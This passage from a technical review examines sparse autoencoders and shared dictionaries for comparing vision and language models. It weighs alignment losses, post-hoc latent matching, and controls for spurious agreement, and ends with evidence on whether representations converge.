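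The published methods used much lower weights than these, partly because real concepts have strengths below 1. If 32 perpendicular vectors contribute equally to an embedding of length 1, each has a strength of about 0.18. The group-sparse thresholds then fall to about 0.11 for merging and 0.22 for disappearing. Kaushik and colleagues chose a λ of 0.05, which by this estimate would merge only directions with a cosine above about 0.8. They rejected 0.1 and 0.2 because higher weights reduced the average number of active latents below 32, which fits the prediction that a strong penalty switches latents off.

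The Aligned SAE's weight of 0.0001 is even smaller. Some software averages the squared error over the embedding dimensions instead of summing it. For CLIP's 512 dimensions, this would make 0.0001 equivalent to about 0.05, but even then the loss would merge only directions with a cosine above 0.95. So at the recommended weights, neither loss should merge the two baseball vectors, whose cosine is 0.58. The trade-off that Lee and colleagues describe exists, but it may not be what limits these methods in practice. Their calculation also covers only one concept with one active latent, whereas a real SAE combines dozens of latents that can compensate for one another's errors.

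### Renumbering instead of merging

Lee and colleagues propose keeping the directions separate and matching the latents afterwards. They train one SAE on images and one on captions, each with half as many latents as the shared SAE. Then they compute the correlation between every image latent and every text latent over the training pairs and match the latents with the Hungarian algorithm. Finally, they renumber the text latents so that matched latents have the same number, which leaves every dictionary vector unchanged.

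They compared this with both alignment losses on the small CLIP model, training on CC3M with 32 active latents. Recall@1 is the share of searches in which the right COCO caption (or image) comes first:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Recall@1, image to text | Recall@1, text to image | Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE, Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
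| Shared SAE, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

The most informative result is in the last two rows, where renumbering alone raises image-to-text recall from zero to 16%, more than twice the best result for a shared SAE. The two SAEs had no common loss, so the correspondence between their latents must already have been in the embeddings. However, CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, so this correspondence is not independent agreement between vision and language.

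Post-hoc matching also needs pairs, about 2.8 million of them, to compute the correlations, and it picks the assignment with the highest total correlation. Some of that total would be due to chance in the training data, but the retrieval test uses different images and captions, so the matches evidently hold more generally. Unlike the alignment losses, post-hoc matching uses pairs only to renumber the latents, so the pairs cannot change what the latents represent.

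The matched latents also worked better for steering. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, Lee and colleagues found the text latent most associated with it and added the matching image latent's vector to embeddings of photographs without the object. Searching with the altered embeddings then returned more photographs of the object than the same procedure did with either alignment loss.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the rival methods. Lee and colleagues used TopK for all the SAEs, so the Iso-Energy loss ran without matching pursuit, and their description of the group-sparse method does not mention its random mask. The group-sparse penalty also shrinks latent values, much as the L1 penalty does. This raises the error even when no two directions merge, so merging may not be the cause of the group-sparse SAE's higher error.

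The lead also depends on the setting. This table gives image-to-text recall and zero-shot accuracy in other experiments by Lee and colleagues:

| Model and active latents | Recall@1, matched afterwards | Recall@1, best shared SAE | Zero-shot, matched afterwards | Zero-shot, group-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP small, 16 | 13.3% | 5.1% | 22.9% | 20.3% |
| CLIP small, 64 | 11.2% | 11.8% | 19.3% | 33.0% |
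| CLIP large, 32 | 22.6% | 18.2% | 35.9% | 45.0% |
| OpenCLIP small, 32 | 21.0% | 10.1% | 29.2% | 34.3% |
| OpenCLIP large, 32 | 27.4% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 53.9% |

With 64 active latents, the group-sparse SAE has slightly higher image-to-text recall, but post-hoc matching still has higher text-to-image recall. In the large OpenCLIP model, the lead of 0.3 points is well within the variation between runs. Even the shared SAE without an alignment loss reached 26.5% in that model, so the split does much less harm there. Zero-shot classification is mostly better with the group-sparse loss, by as much as 14 points.

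A possible reason is that ImageNet's class names are short phrases, unlike the captions used for the matching. A text latent matched to an image latent on web captions may be inactive for a bare class name. The group-sparse SAE uses one encoder for all texts and images, so it doesn't depend on matching latents correctly. Neither approach is best for every purpose.

### Is a distance of 0.42 large?

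The case for different directions depends on the distances between matched latents, which lack a proper baseline. Dictionaries vary between seeds, so matched latents from two SAEs trained on the same images would also be some distance apart, but Lee and colleagues do not report that distance. Dhimoïla and colleagues report an average distance of 0.31 between TopK dictionaries trained on CLIP with different seeds. This can't serve as the baseline because it covers all latents, not just well-matched ones, and the type of distance isn't specified, but it does make 0.42 look less remarkable.

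How much of the baseball latents' 0.42 distance comes from variation between seeds probably depends on how often those latents are active. The most used latents in the SigLIP 2 dictionary of Papadimitriou and colleagues had an average distance of only 0.08 between seeds. If the baseball latents are similarly reproducible, most of the 0.42 needs another explanation, but if they are rare, variation between seeds might explain all of it. Finding larger distances for rare concepts would not show whether seed variation or weak alignment is the cause, because CLIP's training should also align rare concepts least, according to Lee and colleagues.

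The matched latents may also represent slightly different concepts. With a correlation of 0.67, there are plenty of cases where one is active and the other isn't. Photographs of baseball usually show grass and uniforms, while captions about it mention players and bats. An SAE trained on one modality could include some of this context in its baseball vector, and the vectors would then differ even if CLIP had a single direction for baseball itself.

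Lee and colleagues make a more general argument from the modality gap. They prove that if matching embeddings point in different directions, at least one concept must have different directions in images and text. But the proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts with the same strengths. Suppose the embedding of a dog photograph is the sum of a dog vector and a constant shared by all images, and the embedding of its caption is the sum of the same dog vector and a constant shared by all texts. If the three vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the two embeddings have a cosine of only 0.5. The high-energy latents that Dhimoïla and colleagues found look very much like such constants, so the gap by itself is not evidence that shared concepts change direction.

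Experiments with artificial data don't identify the cause either. When Lee and colleagues gave shared concepts identical directions, an ordinary shared SAE recovered them better than separate SAEs. Dhimoïla and colleagues' ordinary SAE failed on data with nearly identical directions, but their data also contained strong image-only and text-only vectors, and their SAE used matching pursuit. Either could explain the difference in results. When Lee and colleagues gave shared concepts different directions in images and text, post-hoc matching beat both alignment losses, but they had built that heterogeneity into the data.

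The two positions also differ on what counts as a concept. In the artificial data with different directions, Dhimoïla and colleagues treat separate image and text latents as correct and credit their method with not inventing shared ones. Lee and colleagues would describe the same two latents as one shared concept that the SAE had split. Both could well happen in real embeddings, with the SAE splitting some concepts that have nearly the same direction for images and captions, and CLIP using different directions for others. Neither Kaushik and colleagues nor Dhimoïla and colleagues seem to have published a reply.

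A fairly simple experiment could estimate the share of each. Researchers would train two SAEs on different sets of photographs, match their latents by correlation on a third set, and do the same for an image SAE and a text SAE. If image and text latents were much further apart than pairs of image latents with the same correlation and frequency, the extra distance would measure how far CLIP's own directions differ.

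## Can joint training manufacture agreement between models?

Joint training can produce a latent that looks shared even though each model uses it for something different. It can also favor what the models have in common and leave out the rest, which makes the models look more alike than they are. The usual measures, R², co-firing and label overlap, often miss both problems because they depend on the same kind of paired inputs as the training.

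### Concepts that often appear together

Suppose we train a dictionary on an image model and a text model, and one latent is active for photographs of snow. Of the captions for these photographs, 60% mention skiing. The text model's activation contains a skiing direction with strength 1 if the caption mentions skiing and 0 otherwise.

The cross-reconstruction loss rewards the image code for predicting the caption's activation. If the snow latent has the value 1 and its caption-side vector is a skiing vector of length w, the expected squared error is

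E(w) = 0.6 × (1 − w)² + 0.4 × w²

Without a skiing vector (w = 0), the error is 0.60. Setting w = 0.6 minimizes it at 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Training therefore gives the snow latent a vector for skiing on the caption side. The latent then looks shared, although neither model represents snow and skiing as the same thing.

Joint training manufactures agreement most directly in SPARC and SharedSAE, which train each source's decoder on the other sources' codes. In a universal sparse autoencoder, the training loss instead pushes the encoders to agree. For example, an image encoder could lower the loss by activating the text model's skiing latent whenever it processes an image of snow.

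New photographs from the same collection would not reveal the mistake. Suppose 10% of all photographs show snow, and captions mention skiing for 60% of those and no others. Always guessing the average then gives a mean squared error of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.056, while predicting from the snow latent gives 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024. The latent's R² for the skiing direction is therefore 0.57, and it would be about the same on held-out pairs. Detecting the mistake would require photographs that show only one of the two concepts, such as a snowy street without skis or a skier on a dry artificial slope.

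### Two concepts in one place

TopK also encourages merging concepts, because it limits how many latents can be active. With SPARC's common mask, one latent can represent snow in the image model and skiing in the text model, because each model has its own vector and value for it. Its text value is 1 when the caption mentions skiing and 0 when it doesn't. The two concepts then need only one active latent instead of two, and each model can still reconstruct its own activation perfectly.

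The saving can be large. Suppose three sources have no concepts in common and share 64 active latents per photograph. Each source gets about 21 active concepts if every latent belongs to one source, but 64 if every latent combines one concept from each. The cross-reconstruction loss doesn't reliably prevent such combinations, since a latent that combines snow and skiing predicts captions better than no prediction at all.

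In a crosscoder, each latent has a single value for both models, so a merged latent leaves some error. For the snowy photographs, the best merged latent leaves a squared error of 0.17 out of a total of 1.6, or about 10%. Training would still produce the merger whenever the latent it frees reduces the error elsewhere by more than that. Nobody seems to have measured how often such mergers happen, though Ognev and colleagues warn that a badly chosen K can entangle concepts.

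### Common masks and selective dictionaries

A common mask also makes the sources agree on which latents are active, regardless of what those latents represent. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues call it a hard structural constraint. Ognev and colleagues measured its effect in language models by listing the 50 places in a text where each latent had its highest values and counting how many two models shared. With a common mask, the median was 34 for SPARC and 33.5 for SharedSAE. When each model selected its own latents, SPARC's median fell to 0 and SharedSAE's only to 31.5. Part of SPARC's fall comes from rarely used latents. Over equally large sets of the most used latents, the medians were 19 for SPARC and 33 for SharedSAE, compared with 13 for separate SAEs matched after training.

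Joint training can also exaggerate agreement through selection, even when every shared latent is real. Suppose two models have 100 concepts each, 50 of them in common, so that a third of the 150 distinct concepts are shared. A joint dictionary with room for 100 will tend to include all 50 shared concepts, because each lowers the error in both models, and only 50 of the other 100. Half of its latents are then shared. With room for 60, the share rises to 83%. The proportion of shared latents in such a dictionary is therefore not a measure of how much the two models have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge this bias toward shared concepts in ordinary crosscoders.

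### Shuffled pairs

The most direct test of the training objective would be to retrain the dictionary with every photograph paired with another photograph's caption. If the sharing scores drop to chance, the original scores depended on real links between photographs and captions. If they stay high, the architecture or the measure produces high scores by itself.

Shuffling captions only among snowy photographs would expose the false snow and skiing latent. Snow would still predict skiing 60% of the time, so the latent's error would stay at 0.24, while the error of a latent that really represents skiing in both models would rise from near 0 with the true pairs to 0.24. Shuffling all the captions would not expose the false latent, because it would also destroy the correlation between snow and skiing that created it.

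Ognev and colleagues ran a weaker version of the test after training. They shuffled the numbering of the latents in each model 100 times, swapping only latents that the model used about equally often. SharedSAE's actual agreement was higher than in any of the permutations. The correlation expected by chance between a latent's values in two models was about 0.

The permutations also showed that one measure is poor. A score for how evenly the four models use a latent, with a maximum of 4, was 3.88 in SharedSAE and still 3.65 with permuted numbers. This casts further doubt on firing entropy, a similar measure that Thasarathan and colleagues used. But permuting the numbers tests only the measures, because the dictionary still learned from true pairs.

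*ChronoLens* (2026), which studies language change, comes closer to the full test, though it guards against false differences rather than false agreement. It trains a second crosscoder on data that mixes the conditions being compared, such as time periods. The real crosscoder passes only if it has at least twice as many condition-specific latents as the one trained on mixed data.

In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained 12 crosscoders on two identical copies of a language model's activations, and none had a latent specific to one copy. This is reassuring for studies of fine-tuning, but it doesn't test for false agreement, because the copies really are the same. That test would require sources that have nothing in common.

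### Untrained networks

Two models can also agree simply because they receive the same input. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much structure an SAE finds in a network that has learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained TopK SAEs on the activations. Another language model then described a sample of latents and used each description to try to identify which of the highlighted words activated the latent.

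In the largest model, trained and random networks had almost the same scores, and reconstruction was often similar. The gap was wider in small models. As a further check, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so it received no consistent information about words. The descriptions then did little better than chance.

The latents themselves were different. In trained networks, latents in later layers respond to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in random networks they remain tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues suspect that text already has a sparse structure and that random networks preserve or even amplify it. The result may not hold for every kind of data. They cite earlier work on chess games in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

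A shared dictionary for two untrained language models would probably contain common latents for individual words. Untrained vision models may similarly preserve colors and edges. The universal dictionary's latents for yellow and blue are therefore weaker evidence of learned agreement than its latent for dog faces.

The control would be to train the same shared dictionary on untrained copies of the models. If co-firing and cross-model R² stayed nearly as high, they would not be evidence that the models had learned the same concepts. If they fell sharply, or if the models still shared only latents for simple properties, the agreement found only in the trained models would have to come from what they learned. Dravid and colleagues ran a similar control on their search for matching single neurons and found hardly any matches in untrained networks. But a trained dictionary can combine many neurons,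 so it has more ways to find a match.

### Different seeds

Many latents in a universal dictionary have no close counterpart in an ordinary SAE of the same model, but ordinary SAEs trained with different random seeds also differ from one another, and that difference is the baseline for comparison. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with different seeds, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder vector and its dictionary vector both matched the same latent in the other SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Two of the SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and about 35% of latents appeared in only one of the nine.

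Roughly 58% of latents are missing from any one other run, but only 35% are missing from all eight others. About 40% of the latents missing from one run would therefore turn up in at least one of the other seven. Before calling a latent a product of joint training, researchers should look for it in several ordinary SAEs. If it turns up there, joint training probably didn't create it. If it recurs in every joint run but never in an ordinary one, it may be a compromise between the models.

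Starting from the same random seed can create matches between dictionaries even without a joint loss. Paulo and Belrose mention an earlier study that matched latents between neighboring layers of Gemma 2. They later learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in the collection it used had started from the same seed, so they think the matches likely depend on the shared seed. Separately trained dictionaries should start from different random weights if they are to be compared.

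High cosines aren't sufficient either. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares SAEs for copies of a language model trained from different seeds. For Pythia, the average best cosine between dictionary vectors was 0.91 to 0.93, but applying one copy's SAE to the other copy's activations gave a worse reconstruction than guessing the mean. Rotating the activations first fixed this.

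Reproducible dictionaries seem to be more accurate, at least in artificial data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built activations from known concepts in 16 settings and compared seven training methods. Methods whose dictionaries agreed more between seeds also recovered the truth better, with a correlation of 0.90 for the vectors and 0.99 for the latent values. Their own method, which replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best code of each activation, recovered nearly everything in every setting.

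In the same experiment, with 12,288 equally common true concepts, a TopK SAE explained 40% of the variance, although its vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18 with those of the true concepts. A cross-model R² of that size would therefore not establish that a dictionary contains the right concepts.

A joint objective could still lead to the same mistake in every run. The correlation between snow and skiing is in the data, so a new seed doesn't remove it. Latents that recur across seeds may also have little to do with a model's behavior. Fujisawa and Kondo compared a language model with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The latents specific to one version recurred across seeds, but the effect of removing them was no more specific to the mathematics task than the effect of removing random latents of similar size.

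*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a latent from one DINOv2 SAE has the same effect on the output as removing its match from another. The share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11, so a matching direction is a less reliable sign of a matching effect earlier in the network. This is consistent with results from joining two vision models at different depths.

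### A linear map without a dictionary

A linear regression from one model's activations to another's measures how much is predictable without a sparse code. If the regression predicts about as well as the shared dictionary, the common information was available in a simple form, and the dictionary mainly made it easier to interpret. If the dictionary does much better, either the models share information in a way that a linear map can't capture, or the test leaked information from the target.

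SharedSAE's R² was 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the regression's in all twelve directions between its four models. The gap was largest where the regression did worst. Nonlinear agreement between the models could explain this, but SharedSAE also had help from the target model in this test, and that help may matter most where the models are hardest to predict from each other.

A second experiment by Ognev and colleagues avoids the common selection by selecting latents separately for each model. The researchers fitted maps that could use every latent in one model to predict every latent in the other. These maps had an R² of 0.66 to 0.70, while copying each latent's value to the latent with the same number, after adjusting its scale, gave 0.69 to 0.74. If the numbering were arbitrary, the fitted maps would have done far better than copying. This is good evidence that latents with the same number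 carry equivalent information in SharedSAE, though not that the models had equivalent concepts before the joint training.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) first uses linear adapters to map several language models into a common space, then trains one ordinary SAE there on activations from four models. Although the SAE has no loss term that rewards sharing, the inputs that most strongly activated a latent in different models had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.57 across 590 candidate latents. Much of the agreement therefore doesn't require a joint sparse objective, though the adapters may have created some of it.

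The SAE explained 86% to 87% of the variance in the four models, and 89% in OLMo, whose activations it had not trained on. The better result on a new model is surprising. As with CLIP's result in the test by Zhu and Luo, the adapter may have made the activations easier to reconstruct.

### When a learned map succeeds without common meaning

A linear baseline can't rule out false agreement, because a regression on paired data would also learn to predict skiing from snow. Research on model stitching, the technique that joined SigLIP 2 to DINOv2 through a trainable connector, offers more extreme cases of false agreement. One network, the sender, supplies the early layers, and the other, the receiver, supplies the later ones. Researchers often take high accuracy in the stitched model as a sign that both networks represent similar information.

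Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one image classifier on grayscale handwritten digits and another on plain patches of color, with one color for each class. They then trained a connector from the color network to the digit network, using only the color images and their class labels. The combined network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, while the digit network alone had scored 99% on digits.

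The researchers also replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to make 6,000 examples around each. The connector successfully fed these into a digit classifier too. It only has to move each of the ten clusters to where the receiver represents the matching digit, and the labels provide the matches. The researchers had similar success with harder tasks, including a connection between a network trained on ImageNet and one trained to recognize birdsong.

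Paired inputs in a shared dictionary work much like these labels. If every photograph of a dog comes with a caption about a dog, the pairs show which activations belong together, regardless of what the models represent. The stitching results therefore mean that successful translation by itself is weak evidence of common meaning. They don't make every shared dictionary suspect, because predicting a whole activation is harder than choosing among ten classes.

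*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the problem to ordinary stitching ignoring invariances, the changes in the input that a network doesn't respond to. For the digit and color networks, one could change the color while keeping the digit, then change the digit while keeping the color. A latent that has the same meaning in both models should respond the same way in both.

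One could also add to a shared dictionary a fake model that represents each image as a random vector for its ImageNet class, plus noise. If DINOv2 shared as many latents with this fake model as with SigLIP, the method would only be detecting class membership. If it shared far more with SigLIP, the agreement would include visual concepts beyond the class labels. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a related test of stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the connector learns on its own.

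### Massive activations

Some networks produce a few values far larger than all the others, called massive activations. These can make a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), account for nearly all the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that PC1 held more than 90% of the variance in the middle layers of eight of ten language models.

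This can make R² almost meaningless. If an SAE reconstructs PC1 nearly perfectly, then

unexplained share outside PC1 ≈ (total unexplained share) / (1 − PC1's share of the variance)

In layer 8 of DINOv2, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the patch activations. A sparse autoencoder left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but it left 34% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Similarly, a SigLIP code that predicted PC1 of these DINOv2 activations perfectly, and nothing else, would have a cross-model R² of 0.96.

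PC1 can also affect how latents match. For SAEs trained on DINOv2, 29% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7 in an SAE trained from another seed. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training, the share fell to 17%, while removing a random direction barely changed it. Many of the original matches may have come mostly from a shared PC1 component.

It is unclear how much this matters for the universal sparse autoencoder, which uses standardized activations from DINOv2's last layer. PC1 may be weaker there, as in the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, where its share was only 11%. The problem does not arise for SharedSAE, since Ognev and colleagues found no such outliers in the layers they used.

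Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders on four pairs of activations from Pythia 1.4B. They ranked the latents by how much the reconstruction error rose without them, and checked how many of the top 50 recurred between seeds. The percentages therefore describe agreement between training runs, not between the two sources:

| Pair of sources | Top 50 recurring | Top 50 recurring, PC1 removed | All latents recurring | All latents recurring, PC1 removed |
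|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of layer 12 | 2.7% | 91.3% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| The same, with PC1 doubled in one copy | 3.7% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 93.0% | 72.7% | 71.8% |
| Layer 12 during and after the model's training | 2.7% | 93.0% | 69.7% | 66.4% |

When PC1 is present, almost all the latents that look most important depend on the random seed. Several latents can combine in many ways to form one strong direction, and each run finds a different combination. Studies of shared concepts often start from the latents with the highest energy or importance, so they could easily describe latents that would not appear with another seed. Removing PC1 makes little difference to the dictionary as a whole.

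The choice of penalty also affected how many latents seemed to belong to one source. For layers 12 and 16, a penalty on summed vector lengths, at its weakest setting, made 28% of the latents exclusive to one layer, while a penalty on joint length made none exclusive. But the weakest setting allowed about 2,700 latents to be active at a time. With a more typical 63 or so active, only 1% were exclusive, so the choice of penalty matters much less in a properly sparse dictionary.

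The useful control for a shared dictionary is to remove the first principal component from every source and retrain. Any agreement that remains cannot come from that one dominant direction. If the cross-model R² drops sharply, the original value mostly measured how well one model predicts the other's outliers.

### When is a bias toward sharing justified?

A defender of joint training can reply that every dictionary depends on some assumption. Ordinary SAEs assume sparsity and learn different dictionaries from different seeds, so they are not a neutral standard. If two dictionaries reconstruct DINOv2 equally well and only one also works for SigLIP, it is reasonable to prefer the one that works for both.

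Delisle and Tan's results include an example of a harmless preference. In GPT-2, adding a small penalty on the latent values raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred between seeds from 6% to 95%, while reconstruction error and sparsity changed by less than 1%. The penalty selected among solutions that fit the data almost equally well. A preference for shared concepts could work the same way, provided that it barely worsens each model's own reconstruction.

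Where it does suffer, the objective may be overriding real differences, for example by merging directions that Lee and colleagues found to be distinct in images and text. Testing a method on artificial data with known concepts can show whether it does this. The weak alignment reward of Dhimoïla and colleagues passed such a test.

Testing the prior in real models requires predictions that the prior did not help make true. Held-out data can provide such a test if it breaks the correlations in the training data. SharedSAE's agreement stayed essentially the same on Wikipedia text, although its training text came from a different web collection. The agreement is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one collection, but it could still come from ordinary correlations between words, many of which would hold in both.

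Interventions are a more decisive test. Adding the snow latent's vector to the image model's activations would move its output toward snow, while adding the corresponding vector to the text model's activations would move its output toward skiing. This difference would appear however often the latent fires in both models together. If a latent moved both outputs toward the same concept, including on inputs where related concepts are absent, that would be good evidence that joint training discovered the agreement rather than manufactured it.

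Evidence from interventions is mixed. In SharedSAE, if a latent's description fits well in one model, it usually fits well in the others, with a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation is only 0.37 to 0.46 for how well steering with the latent produces the described concept. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only partial agreement in function. Jiralerspong and Bricken got a stronger result when they transferred sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, but it concerns one behavior and a combination of latents.

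### Which controls did the main papers run?

None of the papers in the table seems to have retrained its shared dictionary on shuffled pairs or on untrained networks. SharedSAE's permuted latent numbers are the closest substitute. A dash means the paper does not seem to report the control.

| Method | Different seeds | Linear map without a dictionary | Each source selects its own latents | Artificial data with known concepts | Intervention on a model's output |
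|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal sparse autoencoder | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Crosscoder, Minder and colleagues | – | – | No, one common code | – | Yes, predictions of the chat model |
| Crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken | Yes, five runs | Only to translate vectors | No, one common code | Yes | Yes, steering |
| SPARC | – | – | Only in separately trained versions | – | – |
| GB-SAE | – | Yes, for retrieval | Yes | – | – |
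| SharedSAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes, steering and replaced activations |
| Group-sparse autoencoder, Kaushik and colleagues | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Aligned SAE, Dhimoïla and colleagues | Only for ordinary SAEs | – | Yes | Yes | Only on embeddings, for retrieval |
| Separate SAEs matched afterwards, Lee and colleagues | Yes, for retrieval scores | – | Yes | Yes | Only on embeddings, for retrieval |

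## Do vision and language models agree when no dictionary forces them to?

Researchers can compare two models without training a dictionary on both. They can check which inputs each model represents similarly, fit a simple map between the models' activations, or transfer a direction from one model to the other and observe the output. These tests give an independent estimate of how much agreement a shared dictionary could capture. Most suggest that vision and language models agree well on broad categories but much less on finer distinctions.

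### Counting common neighbors

When Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, their main evidence was a measure called mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap. It needs a collection of images with captions:

- The vision model computes an activation for every image, and the language model computes one for every caption.
- For each image, find the k other images with the most similar activations. For its caption, find the k most similar captions.
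- Count how many items are in both lists, divide by k, and average over the collection.

Suppose k is 10, and the lists for a photograph of a lighthouse and for its caption share two items. That pair scores 0.2. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about k divided by the size of the collection.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10 nearest neighbors. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbors with DINOv2, but the overlap was small. In the same setting, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured an overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, which is little more than one shared neighbor in ten on average. Chance gives about 0.01.

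The measure uses the pairing of images and captions to compare the lists, without fitting a map between the two spaces. It comes closest to the third sense of "shared", in which directions match in a common space. If two spaces differed only by a rotation, every list would match, but matching lists don't establish this, because two spaces can have the same nearest neighbors and quite different distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank such criteria by strength and conclude that the hypothesis is a claim about the strongest form of agreement, while its evidence comes from some of the weakest criteria.

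A collection of 1,024 items is also sparse. If it contains only a few cars, both models will list them as neighbors of any other car because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the vision model may find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the two models' neighbor lists fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

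The larger collection makes the test much stricter, since the models must find the same ten items among 15 million instead of 1,024. That can't fully explain the drop in overlap between images and text, because pairs of models from the same modality kept their overlap as the collection grew. The overlap between images and text also held steady when k was always 1% of the collection. The models thus agree on roughly which 1% of the collection is similar to a given item, but not on the order within it.

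Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with newer language models and found that the rise in overlap with model quality leveled off. They conclude that images and text share coarse categories, but that nothing so far indicates convergence to one common representation.

### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can also look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two.

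The first is width, the number of dimensions in an activation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares all the pairwise similarities in two models at once. For two sets of independent random numbers, with n inputs and d dimensions each, the standard version of CKA is about d / (n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 dimensions and 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions. The chance level of the neighbor measure is k / (n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

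The second is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they try every combination and report the best score. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 384 combinations, and comparing it with an 80-layer one gives 960. With more combinations, the best score tends to be higher by chance alone.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of the inputs many times and recompute the score each time, including the search for the best layers. They take a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the threshold. They then set any real score below it to 0 and rescale the rest so that a perfect match remains 1.

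After this correction, global measures such as CKA largely stop growing with model size. The overlap of nearest neighbors between images and text remains significant, but the agreement in distances between nearby items does not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on a common geometry.

How local this agreement is depends on the size of the collection. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the surviving "local" agreement is the same coarse agreement on categories that they found. Their reading seems better supported, because Gröger and colleagues used only small collections. The correction also shows only that the overlap isn't due to chance, and an overlap of 0.135 can be highly significant even though most neighbors differ.

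### A theorem about separately trained encoders

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that convergence must happen under certain conditions. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is an encoder that learns from positive pairs, which are pairs of inputs that should get similar vectors. A second term in the loss prevents it from giving every input the same vector. DINOv2 uses a related method, training on different crops of one picture.

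The theorem concerns two or more JEPAs, each trained on its own modality, and makes these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states z, such as "a dog on a beach".
- Each modality m shows every state in its own way, g_m(z), and no two states look the same.
- The positive pairs link the same states equally often in every modality.
- Training finds the best possible encoder, and all the best encoders for a given problem are rotations of one another.

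Then there is one embedding of the world, h, such that every trained encoder f_m satisfies

f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h(z)

where Q_m is a rotation (possibly with a reflection). The proof is short. The loss depends only on which vector each state gets and on which states the positive pairs link. Whether a state arrives as pixels or as words makes no difference, so the image encoder and the text encoder solve the same problem and have the same solutions.

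Real data violate these assumptions. The caption "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs, so text does not distinguish all the states that images do. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly. They prove that the solution is unique for one type of JEPA, but only assume this for the type they train. The theorem therefore explains when to expect agreement, but does not prove that DINOv2 and an ordinary language model converge.

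In practice, it predicts that how well a text encoder can be rotated to match an image encoder depends on the positive pairs used in training. Two captions of one scene share only the scene, and Balestriero and LeCun call them good views. Two damaged copies of one caption also share its wording, so an encoder trained on these bad views uses some of its dimensions for wording, and no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in an image. Language models learn to predict the next word from the text before it. Both come from the same document, so this is more like training on bad views.

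To test this, they trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on texts belonging to 940 million web images. Each image had its original web text and two captions written by another model. For comparison, they trained the same network on the same texts with bad views and with next-word prediction. The scores are the overlap of ten nearest neighbors with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia items:

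| Text model | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| JEPA with good views, 109 million parameters | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.154 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 |
| Next-word prediction, 109 million parameters | 0.111 |
| JEPA with bad views, 109 million parameters | 0.088 |

The 0.184 is the average of three training runs. A fourth run, with a different weight in the loss, reached only 0.121. Including it would lower the average to 0.168.

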